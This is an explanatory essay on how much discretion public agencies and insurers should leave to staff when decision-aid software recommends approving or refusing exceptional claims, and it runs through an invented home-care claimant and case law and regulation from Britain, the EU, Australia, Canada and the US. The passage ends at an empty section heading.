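# Governing staff discretion when AI decision aids recommend approving or refusing exceptional claims

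## Exceptional claims and the staff who decide them

A decision aid is software that turns case data into a score, a category or a recommended decision. Some apply written rules, some apply a statistical model fitted to past cases, and some use a language model to process the text of the file. Public agencies and insurers give these aids to staff who decide claims for home care, disability benefit, housing or medical treatment, or applications for visas and licences. In many of these arrangements a member of staff, called the operator, still makes or signs the decision.

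Recommendations fit ordinary claims best, because the people who wrote the rules or fitted the model worked mostly from ordinary claims. An exceptional claim is one with relevant facts that the general rule or the model leaves out or weighs wrongly. Discretion is the operator's authority and practical ability to choose between outcomes on the facts of the case. An agency that introduces a decision aid has to decide how much discretion to leave with operators and how to supervise their use of it.

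### A home-care claim from application to decision

Ruth, an invented claimant, is 58, lives alone and has an inflammatory arthritis that flares without warning. On about twenty days a month she needs only some help with washing and cooking. On the other ten she cannot get out of bed or dress by herself. She applies to her local authority for home care. The authority's decision aid, also invented, is a points rule. An assessor rates each of five daily tasks (washing, dressing, cooking, eating and moving about the house) at 0 if the claimant manages alone, 1 if she needs some help and 2 if she cannot do it without help. The aid recommends approving the claim if the total is 5 or more and refusing it if the total is lower.

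The assessor exercises judgement before anyone opens the software. When her visit happens to fall on one of the claimant's good days, she has to decide whether to ask what a bad day is like, whether to telephone the daughter who helps out, and whether to request a letter from the hospital. If she does not gather these facts now, probably no one will learn them later.

The assessor then has to turn what she has heard into ratings. Ruth "usually" manages to dress, but the field accepts only 0, 1 or 2. An assessor who rates the day of the visit enters a total of 2, while one who rates a flare enters 9. A careful assessor might try the monthly average, but twenty days at 2 and ten days at 9 average 4.3, which still falls short. No number on the scale can represent a need that is slight on most days and nearly total on the rest. The assessor can describe the pattern in the notes box, but the notes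 don't affect the score. She can also enter the flare ratings because she thinks Ruth ought to get care, which is a use of discretion that a log of overrides would not record. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes a similar failure with a real form, in which an assessor for a state caregiver programme recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

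The operator, who in many offices is not the assessor, now sees a score of 2 and a recommendation to refuse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Here that evidence is in the notes box. An operator with this bias may never open the notes, or may read them and still trust the score.

The operator's options depend on whether the recommendation is binding or advisory. She must adopt a binding recommendation, either because law or policy requires it or because the software offers no other choice, as with the assessment tool in Australian aged care. She must consider an advisory recommendation but may depart from it, which is called an override. If she lacks the authority to override, she may still be able to escalate the case to someone who has it. Administrative law limits how far an agency can restrict overrides and escalation.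 An agency unlawfully fetters its discretion when it applies a policy so rigidly that nobody considers an exception.

Suppose the operator refuses Ruth's claim and she asks for a review. The reviewer can reopen the facts or check the sum. Checking the sum will confirm the refusal, since 2 is less than 5. If Ruth never asks, the authority may not find out that anything went wrong. It learns how approved claimants fare through care visits and reassessments, but it has no such contact with the people it turned away. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are visible only for some decisions, so errors in the others stay hidden.

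### Discretion on paper and discretion in practice

A policy may make every recommendation advisory and require operators to decide each claim on its merits. Whether this helps Ruth depends on how much time and information the operator has. An operator who decides thirty claims in seven and a half hours has fifteen minutes for each. If accepting the recommendation takes two minutes, while overriding it takes forty and needs a manager's signature, most operators will accept it most of the time. If the operator's screen shows the total without the ratings and notes behind it, she also has no basis for disagreeing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticises policies that rely on a person to catch the software's errors, and argues for institutional oversight.

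Political scientists knew of this gap between formal and usable discretion long before agencies bought decision aids. Lipsky's *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) set out an early version of the theory he developed in a 1980 book. Street-level bureaucrats are the teachers, police officers, social workers and benefits staff who deal with the public directly and have some choice in how they treat people. They are trained to respond to the individual and believe they should, but their caseloads are too large, so they work out ways of processing people in bulk. They sort clients into types, ration their time and lower their expectations of what the job can achieve. These routines are reasonably fair at best, and at worst give way to favouritism and stereotyping. Because the routines determine what the public actually receives, Lipsky held that front-line staff in effect make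 the policy they are supposed to carry out.

When a decision aid is introduced, staff are therefore usually already relying on many shortcuts rather than weighing every claim individually. Accepting the aid's recommendation is an attractive new shortcut because it is quick and easy to defend afterwards.

A limit on overrides also affects which claims get one. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who receives a default recommendation in each of a fixed number of periods and can override only a limited number of them. The default gives a housing place to the more vulnerable of two households, but the caseworker can sometimes see that the other household would gain more from it. Let V(t, k) be the most welfare she can expect with t periods and k overrides left. With t periods left, including the present one, she should override only if the gain is at least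 V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1), the value of keeping that override for later. Suppose she has two periods and one override left, with an even chance in each period that the other household would gain more. If the average gain in such cases is 10, the expected value of keeping the override is 5, so she should use it today only if the gain is at least 5.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, multiplying all the gains from overriding by the same factor does not change how often the best policy overrides. That frequency depends on the shape of the distribution. A caseworker does best to save her overrides for rare cases when most gains are modest and a few are enormous, but to use them early and routinely when the gains are similar. Exceptional claims probably resemble the first pattern, so an agency that caps overrides should expect a sensible caseworker to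 leave many small errors uncorrected.

The same researchers examined records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when recent departures had freed places in it, and override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The evidence is descriptive, and staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern. The researchers had to infer the default rule from the data using decision trees, so an override in this study is a departure from that inferred rule, not necessarily from advice on a screen. If home care works at all similarly, Ruth's chances depend partly on the week her file arrives.

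### Rules, standards and the broken leg

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance which facts count and what follows from them, such as approving any claim that scores 5 points or more. A standard states a purpose and leaves its application to the person deciding, such as approving a claim if the claimant cannot live safely at home without help. Louis Kaplow, a scholar of law and economics, compared their costs in 1992. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so a rule saves work overall when similar cases come up often. Agencies write points rules for home-care claims because these are frequent and mostly similar. Writing a rule for a fact that turns up once in ten thousand claims may take more work than it ever saves.

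Many arrangements therefore use a rule for most claims and a standard for the rest. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes such a mixture for courts, and adds a power to override the rule where data errors or unusual facts make it unreliable. The amputee's form is an example of bad data. Ruth's ratings may be accurate for the day of the visit, but her difficulty is what the scale leaves out.

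The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of such an omission in a 1954 book comparing clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas. A formula based on facts such as a professor's age and temperament gives a 90 per cent probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, nobody would still believe that prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula's makers to have included them, but when one occurs it outweighs everything else in the equation.

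Meehl did not mean that people should override formulas freely. Since then, comparisons of human judgement with formulas have on the whole favoured formulas, by a modest margin. People who may depart from a formula tend to see "broken-leg" exceptions where there are none. An exception is real if somebody has established the fact, the formula omits it, and its effect on the outcome is plain, all of which a supervisor can check. Ruth's flares meet these conditions because a hospital letter can confirm them, the score does not account for them, and a person who cannot get out of bed cannot cook. An operator's impression that a claimant "seemed frail" does not qualify, because the five ratings already cover frailty.

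Ruth's case differs from the professor's in that fluctuating illnesses are common. If one claimant in ten has such an illness, the authority's rule is defective, and leaving operators to correct it claim by claim will help only claimants whose operator notices.

### Consistency and individual judgement

The argument for holding operators to the recommendation begins with equal treatment, since two people with the same needs should receive the same care whichever operator opens the file. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that people also lose the ability to plan their lives around decisions that vary with the operator or the date. A fixed budget strengthens the argument. If the authority can pay for 1,000 hours of care a week, ten hours awarded outside the rule are taken from other claimants, whom the operator never meets. Discretion also leaves room for favouritism,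 and for the milder unfairness of granting an override to a claimant with a persistent daughter and a well-written letter but not to a neighbour with the same illness and neither advantage. Human judgement may also be less individual than it looks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* reports findings that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If operators work by rules of thumb anyway, a published rule is at least one that claimants can see and contest. On this view, the authority should respond to Ruth's case by changing the form, so that everyone with a fluctuating illness benefits.

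The argument for individual judgement starts with people whom the rule fits badly. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, traces it to Aristotle, who wanted like cases treated alike but also thought that general statements cannot cover some matters of human behaviour. Individual justice means assessing people on their own circumstances rather than on generalisations about people who resemble them. Adding features to a model does not achieve this, because everyone with the same recorded features still gets the same result, based on what happened to earlier people who had them. A person can look at information outside the model and reason about mitigating circumstances, which Binns gives as one reason for keeping a human in the process. Home care exists so that people can live safely at home, and a refusal that leaves Ruth in bed for ten days a month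 defeats that purpose even if the operator applied the rule correctly. Ruth cannot take her claim to a competing authority. A better form will help later claimants, but it will take time to arrive, and other unforeseen facts will still come up.

These arguments conflict less often than their supporters tend to assume. As Binns observes, the maxim about treating like cases alike does not settle which similarities count. Ruth and a neighbour with mild, steady stiffness both score 2 on the form but need quite different care, so an override for Ruth is compatible with equal treatment as long as the authority does the same for the next claimant with flares. Much of the remaining dispute is about empirical questions, such as how often an unforeseen fact ought to decide a claim and how often operators are right when they depart from the recommendation. An office has good reason to give operators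 discretion if they recognise facts that really justify an exception, but if their overrides mostly follow sympathy or a claimant's persistence, a tighter rule with a good escalation route will serve unusual claimants better.

### Written rules and learned models

Ruth's claim went wrong under a points rule that involves no machine learning. An authority that replaced the rule with a learned model, which takes its weights from data, would still have to decide who may override it, on what grounds and under whose supervision. The main difference is how the authority can find out what its decision aid does.

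Staff, claimants and courts can read a written rule. Anyone who looks at the five ratings and the threshold can work out that flares don't count. But the running software can differ from the published rule, because programmers make mistakes when they turn a policy into code, and where the policy is vague they may decide what it means themselves. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses this danger at length.

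An authority using a learned model has to know what the developers trained it to reproduce or predict. A model trained on past awards would copy the habits of past assessors, including any habit of rating the day of the visit. The usefulness of a model trained to predict an outcome depends on how well that outcome represents the agency's goal. The textbook chapter recounts a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an American healthcare algorithm whose developers had used costs as a measure of need. Black patients cost less than equally ill patients who were not black, because of disparities in seeking and receiving care, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit from extra support. A home-care model trained on spending could repeat the error for any group that has had trouble getting care.

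Some learned models, such as a decision tree with four or five branches, are short enough to read. Many others are too long, so the authority has to test them from outside. A tester runs Ruth's record, notes the recommendation, then changes only the number of flare days from ten to none and runs it again. If the output stays the same, the model either gives flares no weight in a case like hers or never received that fact. The tester then repeats the exercise with other facts and other records. With a language model, the tester also has to vary the wording, since the same facts in different words can produce a different answer. This testing covers only the combinations that somebody thinks to try, so it can miss the facts that make a claim exceptional, and the operator handling the claim may be the first person to come across them.

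## What the law requires of the human decision

Before an authority introduces a decision aid, its lawyers should establish who has the power to decide a claim, whether the statute leaves that person a choice, and whether the software's output may lawfully decide the claim. The answers determine whether a recommendation can be binding.

Legislation usually gives the power to a minister, the head of a department or a council, who then delegates it to staff. An operator without a delegation cannot lawfully refuse a claim, and the software supplier has no power over claims. A legislature can authorise computers to make decisions. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law then treats as the department head's own, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation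 in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Such a provision makes clear who is responsible for the decision, but it does not necessarily allow a program to exercise a discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, notes that the courts have given no definitive guidance on whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to take independent legal advice before automating one.

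Whether a statute gives an official a choice often depends on a single verb. If she "may" approve a claim, she normally has discretion. If she "must" or "shall" approve it once certain conditions hold, she decides only whether they hold. Deciding that can still take a good deal of judgement, since a condition such as "without a reasonable excuse" requires her to weigh the claimant's circumstances.

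### Fettering and British Oxygen

The leading British case on fettering is the House of Lords decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). The Industrial Development Act 1966 provided that the Board of Trade "may" make grants to businesses for new machinery and plant. The Board had a rule against grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so it stood to lose at least £800,000 at the standard grant of 20 per cent. It argued that the Board could not bind itself to such a rule.

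Lord Reid, who gave the main speech, held that the Board could have such a rule. He said that a large authority that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have developed a policy, perhaps one precise enough to call a rule. He saw no objection to this as long as the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", which did not require an oral hearing. The Board's officials had carefully considered the company's arguments, so the challenge to the £25 rule failed.

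The judgment leaves agencies wide discretion. One of the judges, Viscount Dilhorne, doubted whether officials should have to consider applications that were bound to fail under the policy, though he accepted that people could ask for the policy to be changed. On Lord Reid's reasoning, a home-care authority with a discretionary power could lawfully adopt Ruth's points rule and refuse most claims that score below 5. But Ruth has something new to say when she reports her flares, and an authority would be shutting its ears if no one with power to depart from the score ever read the assessor's notes. The same would probably be true if the operator read them but her software offered only a "refuse" button, although the House of Lords did not consider software.

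The rule against fettering protects discretion that the legislature has granted, so it does not apply where the legislature has made a formula decisive. Under the 1966 Act, for example, the Board "may" make a grant, but the amount "shall be" 20 per cent of the expenditure, or 40 per cent in development areas. An official who approved a grant for £1,000 of plant in an ordinary area had to pay £200. Even if the applicant was struggling, she could not pay £250, and he could not complain that she had ignored his circumstances. Australia's aged-care legislation similarly ties decisions to the output of an assessment tool.

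An agency cannot give its own formula this force by calling it binding in a staff manual or by buying software that accepts only one answer. Even when a formula is decisive, people can still challenge the decision on some grounds. The official in the example still had to decide correctly whether the item was plant and whether it was new, just as an assessor must still rate a claimant's needs accurately.

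### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

In 2022 the Australian Parliament changed "must" to "may" in its social security law, but the agencies concerned did not update their software. The amendment affected the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of penalties for unemployed people who fail to meet "mutual obligations" such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties.

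A job seeker receives a demerit for each failure without a valid reason. After five demerits, and two checks on whether she can meet her requirements, she enters the "Penalty Zone". Her first failure there costs her one week's payment, her second costs two weeks' and her third leads to cancellation. In most cases, therefore, cancellation comes at the eighth failure, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. She then has to wait four weeks and apply again.

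Section 42AF(2) of the 1999 Act governs that last step. Until April 2022, an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. Since then the official "may" do so. The bill's memorandum explained that a penalty might have no practical effect or be otherwise inappropriate. For instance, a job seeker might miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day. An official who rejected the job seeker's excuse therefore still had to consider whether cancellation was right in her circumstances.

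The software had no step for exercising this discretion. It cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, and officials did not consider the discretion on their own initiative. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system both constrained officials from exercising the discretion and led them to overlook it, and that the cancellations were contrary to law. An official had looked at every case, but only to decide whether there was a reasonable excuse, so checking only that a person took part in each decision would not have revealed the problem.

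Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024 the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellation decisions affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, but on average only 16 per cent of people using the employment service over much of the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. Some of the cancellations might have gone ahead even if an official had considered the person's circumstances, because the law allowed cancellation but did not require it. An ombudsman, not a court, made these findings, but DEWR accepted all the recommendations of the first report.

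The mistake began with a belief that the amendment would change nothing in practice. DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing procedures. Its policy team assumed the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording. Services Australia did ask about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". DEWR replied that it expected no changes to processes, and the Ombudsman found no record of further concerns. The agencies' quality checks also missed the error. DEWR tested the software against its own business rules, which nobody had revised to include the discretion, so software that did not comply with the law could pass.

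External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July, almost ten months after the first warning. Until then, job seekers bore the risk that the department was wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it unclear whether DEWR should have stopped at once in September, but considered that DEWR knew enough to act after the draft advice. Another 45 people received automated cancellations after the July pause under section 42AM, a different provision that concerns people who fail to reconnect with employment services.

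Repairing the damage has taken longer than the unlawful practice lasted. By 1 December 2025 the agencies had paid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the compensation process unfair because job seekers had to search for old records to support further claims, even though the government had made the error. The Point (2026) reported that the government had announced A$44 million to repair the framework, most of it for human decision-makers. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, expected section 42AF(2) decisions to resume in the first quarter of 2027. He also repeated a government commitment to human involvement and discretion where the law requires them. On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two other parts of the framework: cancellations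 for failing to reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work. It was still considering responses to its draft Digital Protections Framework, safeguards that Parliament had required in the same 2022 Act.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law adds a requirement that applies whether or not the benefits statute gives the operator discretion. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Automated processing need not involve machine learning, so a points rule that runs on a computer can qualify.

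Many agencies would argue that their software only recommends and that an operator decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the company had calculated her score, it described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

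Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. On the effects, the referring German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court concluded that the score itself was an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

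The CJEU considered that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank would not have been able to, since it generally did not have the information.

According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law website, the difficult question in the case was whether a score could count as a decision, and the judges resolved it by relying on the German court's description of how banks used scores. The result therefore depends on how a score is used in practice. A contract that describes a score as "advisory" carries little weight if the people who receive the score nearly always follow it. However, the Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and operators who examine every file and find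 that the aid is usually right will also agree with it most of the time. To show that its operators make the decisions, an agency will need evidence of what they examine as well as how often they agree with the aid.

The SCHUFA judgment applies most directly to an agency that buys scores from an outside company. When an authority runs its own aid, no second organisation is involved, and the issue is whether the authority's own decision rests solely on automated processing. Ruth's case is harder still because an assessor visited her and chose the ratings. The judgment does not settle whether a person's work in supplying the data counts as human involvement in the decision if everything after it is automatic.

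Where Article 22 does apply, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition that holds even if the person does not invoke it. A solely automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that provides suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A public authority will usually need an authorising law, while an insurer may be able to rely on the contract or on consent. The safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to put one's point of view and to contest the decision. Claims for care, disability benefit or treatment nearly always involve health data, which brings a stricter requirement for either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards.

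### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health or reliability. Ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

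The new articles relax the general rule by letting an organisation take significant decisions by software alone on most lawful grounds, if it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction still largely applies to decisions that use health data or other sensitive categories of data. To make these by software alone, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent. Without it, there must be a reason of substantial public interest, and the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. So for many benefit and treatment claims, the legality of the arrangement still depends on whether the operator plays a meaningful part in the decision.

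In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says human reviewers should take an active part and not apply the recommendation as a matter of routine. They should weigh and interpret it, consider all the available data and take other relevant factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against it. The regulator wrote this before the Act, for the older wording, so it is a good but not conclusive guide to the new test. An operator who sees only a score of 2 and whose manager rejects every override would not meet several of these expectations. An operator who reads the notes and telephones the daughter could meet them even if she then agrees with the software and refuses the claim.

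British and EU law may diverge on scores that others rely on. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment, but it does not bind them because the CJEU gave it after the UK left the EU. They could still reach the same result under the new wording, since it is not obvious that an official who merely passes on somebody else's score is meaningfully involved in the decision.

Meaningful involvement is also different from lawful use of discretion. The Services Australia officials who examined job seekers' excuses may well have been meaningfully involved in judging those excuses, but they did not exercise the discretion that section 42AF(2) gave them.

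### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates both the design and the use of decision aids. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to help examine visa applications. Its entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies but does not mention claims handling. Ruth's points rule probably falls outside the Act because the recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people, though the Act would cover a learned model that did the same job.

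Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the organisation that develops it, to design the system with a suitable interface so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Such misuse arguably includes operators accepting recommendations without reading them.

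Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider builds some measures into the software where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out. For a home-care model, the provider might display the assessor's notes beside the score and tell the authority to allow enough time to read them.

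The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- Understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies. An operator should be able to recognise a sudden run of refusals for one illness as a possible fault.
- Remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for people's decisions.
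- Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows 0.3, the operator needs to know whether that is a probability, a rank or a share of the maximum award.
- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The law also requires two competent people to separately verify any match made by remote biometric identification, such as a face picked out from camera footage, before anyone acts on it. Some policing, migration, border and asylum uses are exempt from this requirement.

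Most of Article 14 thus deals with what the system makes possible. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A public body that bought a model with a working override function but forbade its operators to use it would struggle to show that they had the necessary authority. But being aware of automation bias does not guarantee that operators will avoid it, and neither article sets a minimum time per case or a rate at which operators must catch errors.

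These duties were to apply to benefits and visa systems from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending regulation has postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including benefits and visas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

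### Canadian and American rules for government agencies

Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019 and has revised it several times. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, including systems based on written rules. If Ruth had applied to a Canadian federal programme that used her points rule, the department would have had to follow the directive. The directive does not apply to provinces or private insurers.

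Before using such a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. Level I is for decisions with little or no effect on people, and level IV is for those with very serious and irreversible effects. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive also requires departments to explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result. This approach usefully fixes the person's role before the first claim arrives, but it relies on the department to rate its own system accurately. The effects of refusing care could seem moderate and reversible on a form that assumes a prompt appeal, but be much more serious for someone who has no help in the meantime.

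Memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies in April 2025, uses a single category called high-impact AI. A system belongs in it if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The "principal basis" test resembles the SCHUFA judgment, since an agency cannot take a system out of the category merely by having an official sign the decision. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover Ruth's points rule, and neither would the EU's AI Act.

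An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. It must also train operators and provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and were then to stop using systems that did not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use.

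The two instruments differ mainly in whether a person must make the final decision. A Canadian department with a level III system must have a person make it. An American agency may meet its general duty of oversight in other ways, unless its programme's statute or another law requires a person to make every decision or only refusals. In both countries the agency must read the benefits statute first, because an internal directive or memorandum cannot give an operator discretion that the legislature withheld or remove discretion that it granted.

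## When staff must follow the recommendation

Suppose the statute allows Ruth's authority to make its points rule binding, and it does. An operator who reads about Ruth's flares in the notes box must still refuse the claim, because her total is 2 and the threshold is 5. The operator has no discretion over the result, but other people's choices still affect what Ruth receives. Policy staff chose the five questions and set the threshold. The assessor chose which day to rate. If Ruth complains, a reviewer will decide whether the ratings were right. How much a binding recommendation harms an exceptional claimant depends on whether any of these people can look at the claimant's circumstances and choose a different result, as the operator used to do.

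### From front-line staff to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how discretion moves when computers take over decisions. It examines student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands, two kinds of mass decision that were already largely automated. Street-level officials, the people in Lipsky's account, meet the public and decide cases themselves. Screen-level officials still decide, but they work through a fixed set of questions on a computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles nearly every case without an official. For instance, a camera photographs a speeding car, and a computer finds the registered owner and issues the fine.

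On their account, much of the choice passes to the people who turn legislation into software. Suppose a grant depends on whether a student lives with her parents. The software's designer has to decide which record proves it and how to treat a student who divides the week between two homes. An official at a counter would have decided this for one student at a time, but the designer decides it for all of them at once, perhaps without noticing that this is a policy question.

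A designer can do some things that an operator cannot, such as adding a question about bad days to the form that Ruth's authority uses. But the designer chooses in advance for a whole class of people and never sees the individual claim, so she cannot provide for a fact that nobody has thought of. Moving the decision from the operator to the designer therefore removes the discretion to decide a claim on its own facts.

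The Dutch examples were also unusually easy to automate, because a traffic fine depends on facts from instruments and registers. A home-care claim starts with an interview, and a person still has to judge what to record. Bovens and Zouridis found that even system-level bureaucracies had officials outside the automated process who answered questions and dealt with objections.

### How Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool works

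Australia's home-care system for older people is a useful test of this account because the facts are much harder to establish there. On 1 November 2025 the government introduced Support at Home, which helps pay for services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that people can stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. The tool includes 11 clinically validated instruments, and the assessor uses those relevant to the person's condition.

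An algorithm then calculates a funding level from the answers. Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three steps. The first identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second assesses how well she already meets her needs, so a daughter's daily help could presumably affect the result. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

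The result may be one of eight levels of ongoing support, a place in a separate programme for people with lower needs, or a finding that the person is not eligible for ongoing home support. The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level can change a person's annual funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000.

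A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. One family complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological illness and substantial needs, faced a ten-to-eleven-month wait. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, which reports the complaint, rightly cautions that a single case cannot measure how well the system works. The case does show that correcting her funding level alone might not have helped her.

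The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing calls the tool rules-based and says it is not AI. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also uses the term "rules-based algorithm". The term describes how the software runs, but not where some of its numbers came from. In an internal email of October 2025, a department official explained that the tool's third step consists of regression equations. A regression takes its weights from data, so the tool combines a written rule with something closer to a learned model. The official added that the published Aged Care Rules set out the first two steps but not the equations. An applicant therefore could not have worked out her own funding level from the Rules.

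### The removal of the override

The legal basis is in two sections of the Aged Care Act 2024. Under section 65, an official called an assessment delegate, the operator in this system, approves a person's access to funded services. Under section 78, the delegate decides the person's classification level and must follow the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 contains the criteria for each level. The department interprets these provisions as allowing only the ongoing home-support level that the software produces. If that is correct, a delegate who adopts the output does not fetter her discretion, because the law gives her none over the level.

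Earlier guidance had led assessors to expect that they could override the result. On 31 October 2025, the day before the Act took effect, the department issued a new manual that confined overrides to two situations. Staff could recommend short-term help, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or support after a hospital stay. They could also recommend residential care, but only if they were not also recommending ongoing home support. They could not move a person from level 3 to level 4. When staff asked whether they could override the algorithm for First Nations people, the department's prepared answer was no, though it encouraged assessors to use the culturally appropriate instruments in the questionnaire.

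Under these exceptions, an assessor who thinks level 5 is too low for someone cannot recommend level 6, but she can set the result aside and recommend a place in a residential home. This is at odds with the programme's aim of keeping people out of residential care. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, co-payments and rising prices among the features of the programme that too often hasten older people's decline.

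The software still had an override function, which prompted the assessor for a reason. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor the function's use from 1 November and raise overrides that broke the guidance with them as part of managing their contracts, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. The aged care software thus offered a choice that the law, as the department understood it, did not allow, whereas under the Targeted Compliance Framework the law gave officials a discretion that the software had no step for.

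The department described the new manual as clarifying the rules. But the decision to remove the override dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to Senate inquiry evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Policymakers therefore had more than a year to tell assessors, but assessors received the final guidance on the eve of the launch. The Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing also heard that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. These groups were the most likely to know which applicants the questionnaire did not fit.

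### The evidence behind the funding levels

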